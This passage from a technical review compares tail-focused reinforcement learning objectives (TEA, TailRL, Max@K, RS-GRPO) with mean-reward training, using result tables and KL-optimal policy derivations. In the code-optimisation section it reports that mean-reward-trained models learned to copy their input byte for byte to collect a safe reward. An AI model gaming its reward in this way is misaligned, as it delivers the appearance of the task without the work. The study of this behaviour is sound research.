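| GRPO-Z over GRPO | 1.58 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| TEA over GRPO-Z | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

TEA's gain over GRPO is largest for single answers, although we would expect a method that trades average quality for better extremes to gain more as more answers are sampled. Its lead over GRPO-Z does grow this way at first, from 0.13 to about 0.6. At best-of-128, TEA beat GRPO-Z on 157 of the 250 prompts and lost on 90, a split too lopsided to be due to chance in which prompts were tested.

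But this lead stops growing at about 16 completions. It should have kept growing if TEA had widened the tail more than GRPO-Z did. Under the Gaussian-tail approximation, best-of-N reward is $a + c_N s$, so the rise from best-of-16 to best-of-128 is about $0.83s$. That rise is 3.75 points for GRPO, 3.85 for GRPO-Z and 3.84 for TEA, which puts $s$ between 4.5 and 4.7 for all three. TEA therefore moved the tail upwards without making it noticeably wider than mean-reward training did. This is surprising because TEA's objective rewards an increase in $s$ 2.6 times as much as an equal increase in $a$. Perhaps it is much easier to raise a small model's overall reward level than to widen the spread of its rewards.

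The choice of checkpoints inflated the gap between TEA and GRPO. The validation rule picked step 100 for GRPO, step 425 for TEA and step 450 for GRPO-Z. Li and colleagues also compared GRPO, GRPO-Z, TEA and Prefix-TEA at step 450, on a larger set of 500 held-out prompts. GRPO's best-of-128 reward was 0.28 higher in that comparison than at its selected checkpoint. As a result, TEA's gain over GRPO fell from 1.34 to 0.99, and GRPO-Z's gain fell from 0.70 to 0.42. TEA's lead over GRPO-Z changed much less, from 0.64 to 0.57, so it is a more reliable measure of the benefit of tail training.

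GRPO-Z is still an imperfect control for the size of the advantages. Judging by the gap between GRPO's single-answer and best-of-2 rewards, the rewards for one prompt have a standard deviation of about 6, so GRPO-Z makes the advantages about six times smaller. The best policy under a KL penalty depends only on the ratio of the reward to the penalty (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*), so dividing the reward by 6 has much the same effect as raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.6. GRPO-Z also evens out the weights of prompts with wide and narrow reward distributions. TEA's largest advantages, by contrast, are larger than GRPO's. A cleaner test would rescale TEA's advantages to match those of GRPO-Z, or tune the KL penalty separately for each method.

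### Why single answers improved too

GRPO directly optimizes the average reward of a single answer, yet TEA scored 1.71 points higher on that measure. This is most likely because the GRPO run fell far short of what mean-reward training can achieve. GRPO-Z, which also trains on the mean, closed 92% of the gap. Tail training has to give up average reward only when the model can't improve both tail and average reward at once, and these runs apparently hadn't reached that point.

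TEA may also have moved further from the reference model, because its advantages are larger and the same KL penalty therefore restrains it less. Li and colleagues don't report how far each trained model moved, so we can't tell whether TEA gained more reward at the same KL divergence.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some improvement. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes an earlier result that, among all policies at a given KL divergence from the original model, the distribution produced by best-of-N selection has the highest win rate against the original model's answers. A model that learns to produce its own best-of-N answers should therefore give better single answers too. TEA doesn't imitate that distribution exactly, so the result makes its single-answer gain less surprising but doesn't guarantee it.

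As expected, four of the five alternatives to GRPO scored lower on single answers, averaging between −1.45 and −1.72 compared with GRPO's −1.13. BoN-max second scored higher than GRPO from best-of-4 onwards, while BoN-max mean and BoN mean only matched it at about best-of-64, and Chow BoN-RL never did. Ousherovitch and Tewari consider this trade-off acceptable, arguing that best-of-N training justifies models that are "less coherent on average, but significantly more capable at peak performance".

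CAT-BoN, the fifth method compared with TEA, scored −0.80 on single answers, better than GRPO but 1.25 points worse than GRPO-Z, and was 0.64 points worse than GRPO-Z at best-of-128. It differs from GRPO-Z only in its rank weights, which put about 87% of the weight on the best completion in a group of 64. Focusing on the top of the group is therefore not enough to produce TEA's gains.

### Fewer training completions and larger deployment budgets

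Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with groups of 16 and 32 and evaluated up to best-of-512. The table shows TEA's gain over a GRPO run with the same group size.

| Completions per prompt in training | Gain at best-of-128 | Gain at best-of-256 | Gain at best-of-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.13 (0.90 to 1.36) | 1.01 (0.74 to 1.32) | 0.87 (0.52 to 1.21) |
| 32 | 1.39 (1.03 to 1.74) | 1.50 (1.10 to 1.89) | 1.43 (0.99 to 1.85) |
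| 64 | 1.57 (1.31 to 1.83) | 1.48 (1.18 to 1.77) | 1.52 (1.15 to 1.87) |

With 16 training completions per prompt, TEA reached a best-of-128 reward of 13.25, which is 1.1 points above GRPO and slightly above GRPO-Z, both trained with 64 completions per prompt. Generating completions takes most of the compute in such training, so this may be the most useful practical result in the paper.

Two results fit the theory less well. Raising the group size from 32 to 64 should halve the bias, but TEA's best-of-512 reward fell slightly, from 15.95 to 15.71. A difference of this size may reflect variation between training runs. With 16 completions, the gain also seems to shrink as $N$ grows, although the intervals overlap. Li and colleagues didn't include GRPO-Z in this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the best-of-512 gain comes from the tail.

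### Other models, prompts and reward models

Four more experiments each changed one component of the main experiment. The first used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The second used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The third drew its prompts from Anthropic's collection of helpful dialogues, and the fourth replaced the reward model with a Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B.

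| Setting | Gain, single answer | Gain, best-of-16 | Gain, best-of-128 | Rise from best-of-16 to best-of-128, GRPO | Same rise, TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 1.71 | 1.49 | 1.57 | 3.75 | 3.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 2.89 | 3.54 | 2.64 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1.07 | 3.34 | 3.82 |
| Helpful dialogues | 0.98 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 4.47 | 4.38 |
| Qwen3-8B reward model | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 1.91 | 1.94 |

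TEA scored higher than GRPO in every setting, but only the two larger models showed the pattern the theory predicts. On Qwen3-4B, the gain more than quadrupled between one completion and 128. Judging from the last two columns, the tail was about 25% wider after TEA than after GRPO on Qwen3-4B, and about 14% wider on Llama-3.1-8B. In the three experiments with the 1-billion-parameter model, the widths differed by no more than about 2%.

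These two results are the best evidence that TEA can change the shape of the tail as well as its level. Without scores for the untrained models, though, we can't tell whether TEA widened the tail or GRPO narrowed it. There is also no GRPO-Z run to test whether rescaling alone explains the results, but that seems unlikely because in the main experiment GRPO-Z's gain over GRPO was smaller at high $N$ than for single answers.

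The gain was smallest with the Qwen3-8B reward model. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model's different scale, but scale explains only part of the difference. Under GRPO, the best-of-256 reward exceeded the single-answer reward by 8.1 points with this reward model and by 14.4 with the original one. The scale is therefore a little over half as large, while TEA's best-of-128 gain is only about a sixth as large. At best-of-256, the interval for the gain just includes zero.

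Apart from this substitution, all the runs used the same reward model. In every run, the model that supplied the training rewards also scored the results. A separate language-model judge also preferred TEA's answers in each setting, though usually by a smaller margin.

### Update directions and the reward distribution

The gradient test described earlier may explain why TEA works. The table lists each method's cosine similarity to the best-of-128 gradient, with 64 completions per prompt, and its rewards after training.

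| Method | Cosine similarity | Single answer | Best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow BoN-RL | 0.14 | −1.72 | 12.01 |
| GRPO | 0.18 | −1.13 | 12.15 |
| BoN mean | 0.49 | −1.63 | 12.19 |
| CAT-BoN | 0.52 | −0.80 | 12.48 |
| BoN-max mean | 0.54 | −1.60 | 12.21 |
| BoN-max second | 0.60 | −1.45 | 12.51 |
| TEA | 0.76 | 0.58 | 13.72 |

The methods rank in almost the same order by similarity as by best-of-128 reward, which suggests that the direction of the update matters. But GRPO-Z, which isn't in the gradient test, doesn't fit this pattern. Its update for any single prompt has exactly the same direction as GRPO's, yet it reached 13.12 and beat all five methods it was compared with. Its advantage over GRPO must come from how it weights prompts against each other and against the KL penalty. Well-chosen settings may therefore matter more than a good update direction.

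Li and colleagues also plotted the rewards of all completions for the 500 held-out prompts. TEA's distribution lies to the right of both the untrained model's and GRPO's, including in the upper tail. They conclude that the gains come from a broad shift towards higher rewards rather than from a few exceptional answers. The best-of-N scores support this for the 1-billion-parameter model, since TEA's lead over GRPO is nearly constant across values of N. The plot alone is weaker evidence because it pools easy and hard prompts, so it can't show how the tail changed for any one prompt.

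### Evidence from other groups

No other group seems to have published a test of TEA by early December 2026. Li and colleagues also produced the earlier results on forecasting best-of-N reward from the tail, so the support for extrapolation comes largely from one team. Several groups have tested the broader idea that training should match the number of completions at deployment. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that the reward transformations that work best for a single answer's win rate differ from those that work best for best-of-4. Ramasubramanian and colleagues say that mean-reward training concentrates rewards around the average, while their TailRL produces a heavier upper tail.

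The closest parallel to the TEA experiments comes from image generation. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the objects that a prompt asks for, then tested it by generating 128 images for each of 800 harder prompts. A vision-language model graded every image from 0 to 1. Their method, QUPO, maximizes a weighted sum of the best-of-$k$ rewards for $k$ from 1 to 16. If the weight on each best-of-$k$ reward were $1/k$, the objective would be TailRL's with the sum stopped at $k = 16$.

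| Training | Single image | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 | Best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.498 | 0.630 | 0.685 |
| Mean reward, divided by standard deviation | 0.219 | 0.347 | 0.479 | 0.597 | 0.647 |
| Mean reward, not divided | 0.207 | 0.355 | 0.501 | 0.624 | 0.673 |
| QUPO | 0.229 | 0.384 | 0.533 | 0.651 | 0.700 |

Both forms of mean-reward training raised scores for single images but produced lower scores than the untrained model at best-of-128, while QUPO stayed above the untrained model throughout. The reversal also happened without dividing by the standard deviation, so the division can't be the cause. Stopping the mean-reward run earlier didn't prevent it either. The comparison with the untrained model shows that mean-reward training damaged the upper tail. QUPO scored only slightly higher than the untrained model at best-of-128, so its main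 benefit at high $N$ was avoiding this damage.

Wang and Ying also ran an experiment relevant to TEA's single-answer gain. When they made all of QUPO's advantages 2.8 times smaller but kept its relative weights the same, the single-image score fell from 0.229 to 0.209, while the best-of-128 score stayed at 0.700. So the size of the advantages alone can change single-sample quality. With the total weight held fixed, shifting emphasis from small $k$ to large $k$ lowered the single-image score from 0.219 to 0.205 and raised the best-of-128 score from 0.692 to 0.701. The trade-off missing from the TEA results thus appears when the size of the advantages is controlled.

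The harm from mean-reward training depended on the task. When Wang and Ying trained on a learned model of human preferences and evaluated with a different preference model, the gain over the untrained model stayed about the same as the number of images rose from one to 128. Chat rewards from a preference model resemble this task more than counting objects in a picture. Mean-reward training may therefore do little damage to the upper tail in the setting where TEA has its results, so tail training would have less damage to repair.

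## Tail training against mean training on tasks with checkable rewards

Damage to the upper tail is easiest to measure in mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker can show whether a model still solves a problem at least once in hundreds of attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models with and without reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning tasks. According to Bagirov and colleagues' summary of the results, mean-reward training raised pass@1, but the models without reinforcement learning had higher pass@k when k was large. Researchers use the term *sharpening* for this pattern, in which single answers improve but the model's behaviour narrows and repeated sampling helps less.

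### How soon the untrained model overtakes

Later studies found the same reversal in many models, but at very different numbers of samples. All the trained models in the table were trained to maximize mean reward.

| Model | Study | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Untrained model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Jiang and colleagues | 9.9% | 11.8% | By 32 samples |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jiang and colleagues | 13.4% | 20.2% | By 32 samples |
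| Qwen3-4B-Base | Parmas and colleagues | 31.0% | 41.1% | From 16 samples |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Jiang and colleagues | 14.8% | 27.7% | Above 256 samples |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Parmas and colleagues | 22.4% | 42.3% | From 512 samples |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Bagirov and colleagues | 21.1% | 25.7% | By 128 samples |

The crossover for Qwen3-4B-Base was at 16 samples in one study and above 256 in another. The two studies used different benchmarks and training recipes. Jiang and colleagues skipped groups whose answers were all right or all wrong, and loosened the limit on how far one batch can raise a token's probability. The amount of sharpening therefore depends on more than the model and the objective.

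Since pass@k on a single problem rises with the success rate, a fall in average pass@k means that the model's success rate fell on some problems. Suppose training raises the success rate on an easy problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on a hard one from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%. Huang and colleagues' theorem about exponentially rare best responses describes an extreme case of this loss.

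### Mazes with rare successes

If sharpening comes from neglecting rare successes, tail training should help most when good completions are rare at the start. Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this with TailRL, which gives more weight to reward levels that few completions exceed. They compared it with GRPO-Z and with RLOO, the leave-one-out form of GRPO.

The first language-model test used mazes written as text on a 17 × 17 grid. A transformer with 3 million parameters learned from example paths, and seven saved copies of it served as starting points. Their chances of producing a shortest path ranged from 0.012% to 0.83%. Half the reward measured progress towards the goal. The other half required reaching the goal and shrank as the path got longer, so only a shortest path earned the full reward of 1. Each method had three training runs of 5,000 updates, and each update used 16 completions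 for each of 256 mazes.

From the weakest starting point, only about half of the updates contained a shortest path. GRPO-Z and RLOO failed to learn reliably in this range, but TailRL learned. PKPO, which trains for max@k, improved from every starting point but had a lower pass@1 than TailRL.

The mean-reward policies lost most of their entropy within a few hundred updates, and their paths stayed about as long as at the start. TailRL's paths kept getting longer, which is necessary for reaching distant goals. Neither TailRL nor the mean-reward methods used a KL penalty here, so only the weights on the completions explain the difference.

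The result was similar on an image task, in which a network drew a box around the main object in a photograph and was rewarded by how much its box overlapped the correct one. TailRL trained with 16 boxes per image did better than either mean-reward method trained with 1,024, both on average overlap and on the best of 1,024 boxes. When every method trained with 1,024 boxes, TailRL's average overlap was higher by about 0.09 on easy images and 0.18 on hard ones, where it reached 0.49 and the others about 0.30.

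### Screen clicking

The next test used larger models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Given a screenshot and an instruction, the model had to output the coordinates of a click. A click inside the target earned 1 point, closeness to the target's centre earned up to 1 more, and a readable answer earned 0.5. Training used about 70,000 examples with eight completions each. To evaluate the models, Ramasubramanian and colleagues sampled 4,096 clicks for each of 1,581 tasks in professional software.

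TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but with more samples, TailRL's pass@k kept rising while RLOO's levelled off. The smaller TailRL model needed 8 samples to match the success rate RLOO reached with 1,024, and the larger one needed 4.

The difference in success rates is smaller than these ratios of 128 and 256 suggest. When a method's pass@k curve is nearly flat, its value at 1,024 samples is close to its value at 10, so a method with a slightly higher curve can match it with very few samples. In the most extreme case, a single TailRL click beat GRPO-Z's pass@1024, although the two methods' pass@1 differed by only a few points. At 128 samples, TailRL's largest lead over the better mean-reward method in any software category was 12 percentage points.

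Each method had only one training run. The practical benefit is also uncertain, because a higher pass@k is useful only if there is a way to recognize the right click among the candidates. The benchmark uses the target's location to do this, but a deployed assistant doesn't have that information.

### Programs that copy their input

On one task, mean-reward training did badly even on mean reward. Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. A rewrite that failed any test got a reward of 0. Otherwise the reward was the speed-up, so a program twice as fast as the original earned 2. A simulated processor measured the running time, which removed timing noise. Copying the original program always earned exactly 1.

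Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. After one pass through the training programs, with 16 completions for each, the methods had diverged completely:

| Measure | GRPO-Z | RLOO | TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs in training | Above 98% | Above 98% | Lower |
| Mean reward in training | Just below 1 | Just below 1 | 2.92 |
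| Best-of-1024 speed-up on new programs | 0.98 | 0.96 | 7.7 |

The models trained on mean reward had learned to copy their input, and in the published example their best answers reproduced it byte for byte. Even the untrained model did better at best-of-1024, with a typical speed-up of nearly 2.

For example, suppose that in a group of sixteen completions, twelve fail, three copy the input and one is twice as fast, which is close to the mix before training.

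| Completion | Reward | GRPO advantage | TailRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a test (twelve) | 0 | −0.31 | −2 |
| Copies the input (three) | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Runs twice as fast (one) | 2 | 1.69 | 18 |

Under GRPO, the three copies have a combined advantage of 2.06, more than the fast program's 1.69. GRPO-Z keeps these proportions. Under TailRL, the fast program's advantage is three times that of the copies combined. As copying spreads, fast programs appear in fewer groups. Once all sixteen completions are copies, every reward is 1, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing more from that prompt.

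Mean reward was a reasonable target in this task because a model that writes faster programs also has a higher mean reward. GRPO-Z and RLOO would have benefited from finding more such programs, but they stopped sampling them too early to learn from them. TailRL's advantage here comes at least partly from better exploration during training, so even a developer who cares only about average reward might want to use it.

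The experiment doesn't show that a tail objective is the only way to prevent the collapse into copying. None of the runs had a KL penalty, and none of the mean-reward runs had an entropy bonus. Either might have delayed the collapse. The mean-reward models had already leveled off, while TailRL was still improving when training ended, so a longer run might have widened the gap.

TailRL produced a lower share of correct programs. That matters little here, because a user who wants a correct but slow program already has one. It would matter more in a task where a wrong answer does serious harm and nobody checks it. Some of the speed-up came from simple changes. In the published example, TailRL's best program used the same algorithm as the original but ran 27 times faster, mainly because it used leaner input and output routines and no longer cleared a table of a million entries.

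### Mathematics and the cost to pass@1

With right-or-wrong rewards, optimizing for one sample conflicts with optimizing for many because the two objectives weight easy and hard problems differently. Parmas and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with eight completions per problem. They compared GRPO-Z with Max@K and with Top-M@K, which averages the best M of K answers. All the tail methods also divided by the group's standard deviation. The results below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

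We can calculate when each method's update vanishes. Suppose three of the eight answers are correct under Max@6. Only five are wrong, so any six answers include a correct one. Every set of six therefore has the same maximum, and all the advantages are zero. The second column gives the largest number of correct answers that still produces an update.

| Training | Most correct answers that still give an update | Qwen3-4B pass@1 | Qwen3-4B pass@256 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B pass@256 |
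|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.0% | 76.4% | 22.4% | 77.2% |
| GRPO-Z | 7 of 8 | 41.1% | 71.9% | 42.3% | 77.6% |
| Max@2 | 6 of 8 | 40.3% | 78.1% | 41.9% | 77.9% |
| Top-2@4 | 5 of 8 | 41.5% | 81.0% | 40.6% | 79.8% |
| Max@4 | 4 of 8 | 35.9% | 78.5% | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Top-3@6 | 4 of 8 | 37.8% | 80.2% | 39.3% | 79.0% |
| Top-2@6 | 3 of 8 | 37.0% | 81.2% | 39.9% | 80.2% |
| Max@6 | 2 of 8 | 31.9% | 76.8% | 33.1% | 79.3% |

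Pass@1 and the values in the second column fall roughly together. Max@6 gives no training signal on a problem once the model gets three of eight answers right, and on Qwen3-4B it leaves pass@1 barely above that of the untrained model. Jiang and colleagues propose that this loss of signal explains why pass@k training tends to hold back pass@1.

Training for a larger K doesn't reliably improve the tail. Max@6 has a lower pass@256 than Max@4 on both models, probably because fewer groups contribute to the update and each estimate is noisier. Top-2@4 is the best compromise in the table. It nearly matches or slightly exceeds GRPO-Z on single answers, and it raises pass@256 by 9.1 points on one model and 2.2 on the other.

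Small differences in the table mean little. Parmas and colleagues also ran Top-1@2, which has the same objective as Max@2, and the two runs differed by up to 1.4 points in pass@1 and 1.3 points in pass@256. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem can move the overall average by two thirds of a point.

Barakat and colleagues propose another reason for lower pass@1, which they call prompt interference. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another. Pass@k training favours hard problems, and if the updates that help on those hurt on the rest, pass@1 can fall instead of just rising more slowly.

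Rank-based objectives can also target two kinds of completion at once. Parmas and colleagues tried to shorten the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With a length penalty on every answer, GRPO-Z collapsed into very short outputs and pass@1 dropped from 42.3% to 15.7%. When they instead rewarded correctness in the best two of four answers and penalized length only in the longest two, pass@1 was 40.3%, almost the same as Top-2@4 without a penalty.

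### Keeping some weight on easy problems

RS-GRPO, the exponential-utility method, gives nonzero weight to every problem that has both correct and incorrect answers. Jiang and colleagues tested it on six mathematics benchmarks with the risk parameter $\kappa$ set to 2. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@32.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
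| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

On these models, RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 3 to 5 points without a meaningful loss in pass@1. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved more problems at least once than GRPO did, but made occasional mistakes on easy ones. Of all the problems, 8% went from no correct answers in 1,024 samples under GRPO to some under RS-GRPO, and 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always correct to usually correct, and 1% changed in the opposite direction.

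The extra weight on easy problems reduces performance in the tail. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two other methods that trained for pass@4 reached a pass@32 of 49.8% and 51.0%, above RS-GRPO's 48.3%, but their pass@1 was more than 2 points lower. Raising $\kappa$ in RS-GRPO also produces at least one correct answer on more training problems, but the average reward grows more slowly. Jiang and colleagues tried starting with a high $\kappa$ and later lowering it or switching to mean-reward training. Neither schedule gave better pass@1 than keeping $\kappa$ at 2 throughout.

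RS-GRPO didn't always preserve the tail. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had lower pass@k at large k after RS-GRPO than before training. For example, the Llama model's pass@32 on the MATH500 benchmark was 89.6% before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting one for training to reach.

Higher entropy doesn't reliably indicate success. TailRL kept more entropy than mean-reward training in all three language-model tasks, and GRPO had the lowest entropy in the RS-GRPO experiments. But entropy didn't rise consistently with $\kappa$, even though larger $\kappa$ led the model to solve more of the training problems.

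### Code graded by the share of tests passed

Partial credit proved important when Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on contest programming problems, with eight completions per problem. Pass@1 fell from 21.1% to 9.2% when GRPO-Z rewarded only programs that passed every test, but rose to 25.7% when it rewarded the share of tests passed. In the image task, training on whether the overlap exceeded 0.5 also did not reward any further improvement. Only 2% of the network's boxes had an overlap above 0.9, compared with 39% under TailRL.

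The max@k method of Bagirov and colleagues corrects for reusing a batch in several updates. They mainly compare it with the untrained model and other best-of-N methods, and report results for ordinary GRPO-Z separately, but the table combines them. Scores are the average share of tests passed by one program or by the best of 128.

| Training | CodeContests, one program | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
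|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 71.0% | 26.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO-Z | 39.7% | 68.8% | 33.9% | 58.6% |
| GRPO-Z, three updates per batch | 40.1% | 70.1% | 34.3% | 60.8% |
| The same, four passes through the data | 40.4% | 70.3% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| PKPO | 38.5% | 64.7% | 33.3% | 53.0% |
| Max@k, centred | 38.9% | 69.3% | 33.8% | 57.9% |
| Max@k, centred and corrected for reuse | 37.0% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

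Training for the maximum reward doesn't guarantee that it will improve. At best-of-128, PKPO did worse than the untrained model on all five programming benchmarks in the study, and the centred version without the correction did worse on the two benchmarks shown. The corrected method beat the untrained model on all five.

The corrected max@k method has a modest benefit over GRPO-Z with three updates per batch. On CodeContests, it gained 1.7 points at best-of-128 but lost 3.1 points on single programs. On LiveCodeBench, it gained 0.8 and lost 0.5. GRPO-Z overtook it on both LiveCodeBench measures after four passes, which took four times as much training. Mean-reward training evidently does not always cause sharpening, and training longer can sometimes repair it.

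PKPO also did badly in experiments by Jiang and colleagues, with lower pass@1 and pass@32 than GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They saw entropy collapse rapidly and blamed PKPO's lack of negative advantages. Training with the centred max@k weights, which do penalise bad answers, gave higher best-of-128 scores than PKPO on all five programming benchmarks.

### Where the methods tie

The methods differ least in single-answer performance when the model already succeeds fairly often before training. In the mazes, TailRL, GRPO-Z and RLOO reached similar pass@1 when training started from models with success rates near 1%. TailRL still did better than the others as the number of samples grew, so testing only one sample per maze would not have revealed the difference.

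The number of samples needed to break even depends on how strongly the objective favours the tail. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Top-2@4 overtook GRPO-Z at 4 samples, Max@4 overtook it at 8, and Max@6 overtook it at 32. Top-2@4 led GRPO-Z by 1.4 points at 32 samples and by 4.6 points at 1,024, where it solved 88.7% of problems, compared with 84.1% for GRPO-Z and 85.9% for the untrained model. The choice among these methods would make little difference to a service that draws four answers per question.

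Tail training also loses its advantage when training groups are too small to contain rare successes. In the mazes, where the starting success rate was 0.024%, TailRL with four completions per maze did no better than the mean-reward methods, which stayed near zero. With 16 completions it learned, and further increases helped less. Larger groups gave TailRL more successes to learn from and also raised the maximum weight it can put on a rare success, so it is unclear from this experiment which change mattered more. RLOO remained at zero even with 256 completions per maze.

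## When mean-reward training on a transformed reward reaches the same policy

Most tail methods compare several completions of a prompt in every update. But when training includes a KL penalty, objectives such as the tail mean, pass@k and max@k each have exactly the same optimal policy as ordinary mean-reward training on some transformed reward. A developer who knew that reward in advance could use any mean-reward method, even one that samples a single completion per prompt.

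### The optimal policy for mean reward

Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. Among all possible policies, the one that maximizes mean reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. For any policy $\pi$, the definition of $\pi_\beta$ implies that $\log(\pi/\pi_\beta) = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - R/\beta + \log Z$. Averaging over completions from $\pi$, multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

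$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$.

The optimal policy is thus the reference model with each completion reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$. If the reference model's rewards are normal with mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, its rewards after reweighting are normal with mean $a + s^2/\beta$ and the same standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1, the reweighting multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every prompt and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct completions unchanged.

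### The optimal policy for the tail mean

Recall that the tail mean is the minimum over $t$ of $t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(R-t)_+]$, reached when $t$ is the threshold. We therefore want

$$\max_\pi\,\min_t\left\{t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(R-t)_+\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right\}.$$

Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, solve this by swapping the maximum and the minimum. A minimax theorem allows the swap because the expression is concave in the policy and convex in $t$. For a fixed $t$, what remains is a mean-reward problem with reward $(R-t)_+/\alpha$, whose solution we already have. Substituting its best value, $\beta\log Z$, leaves a problem with a single unknown number:

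$$\min_t F(t), \qquad F(t) = t + \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\frac{(R-t)_+}{\alpha\beta}\right].$$

If $t^*$ is the minimizer, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\frac{(R(y)-t^*)_+}{\alpha\beta}.$$

The derivative of $F$ is $1 - \Pr(R>t)/\alpha$, where the probability is taken under the policy reweighted using $t$. The derivative is zero at the minimum $t^*$, so exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the optimal policy's completions exceed $t^*$. Therefore $t^*$ is the optimal policy's threshold, which is higher than the reference model's.

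Completions below $t^*$ keep their relative probabilities, however much their rewards differ. Above $t^*$, an extra point of reward adds $1/(\alpha\beta)$ to a completion's log-probability relative to the others, which is $1/\alpha$ times as much as under mean reward.

### An example with five rewards

Suppose the reference model's rewards are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the probabilities in the first column below. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 4$, the threshold is $t^* = 2.20$. The table also includes the mean-reward optimum at $\beta = 2.36$, which has the same KL divergence from the reference model as the tail-mean optimum.

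| | Reference | Mean reward, $\beta=4$ | Mean reward, $\beta=2.36$ | Tail mean, $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | 40% | 29.9% | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Reward 1 | 30% | 28.8% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Reward 2 | 20% | 24.6% | 27.2% | 16.7% |
| Reward 3 | 8% | 12.7% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| Reward 4 | 2% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| Mean reward | 1.02 | 1.32 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Tail mean, best quarter | 2.48 | 2.83 | 3.17 | 3.40 |
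| Best-of-16 | 3.09 | 3.43 | 3.63 | 3.81 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The tail-mean optimum multiplies the probability of each reward from 0 to 2 by 0.83, of reward 3 by 1.9, and of reward 4 by 5.1. A completion with a reward of 2 therefore loses the same share of its probability as one with a reward of 0.

At equal $\beta$, the tail-mean optimum has a higher *mean* reward than the mean-reward optimum (1.43 against 1.32) because its objective has a stronger effect and moves it three times as far from the reference model. At equal KL divergence, the tail-mean optimum shows the expected trade-off, with a mean reward 0.13 points lower and a tail mean 0.23 points higher.

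### Finding the threshold before training

The function $F$ involves only the reference model, so we can find $t^*$ before training. Wang and colleagues did this for *flow models*, which generate an image or a molecule by gradually transforming random noise. Their method estimates $t^*$ from stored samples, then runs ordinary mean-reward fine-tuning once with the reward $(R-t^*)_+/\alpha$. An earlier method fine-tuned the model several times and recomputed the threshold after each run.

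In their molecule experiment, the reward measured chemical stability and $\alpha$ was 0.1. They drew 2,000 molecules from each model in each of three runs.

| Training | Fine-tuning runs | Mean reward | Tail mean, best tenth | Chemically valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.9 | 161.5 ± 10.6 | 87.4% |
| Mean reward | 1 | 29.8 | 167.1 ± 7.2 | 78.3% |
| Repeated thresholds | 3 | 29.7 | 172.5 ± 11.8 | 82.7% |
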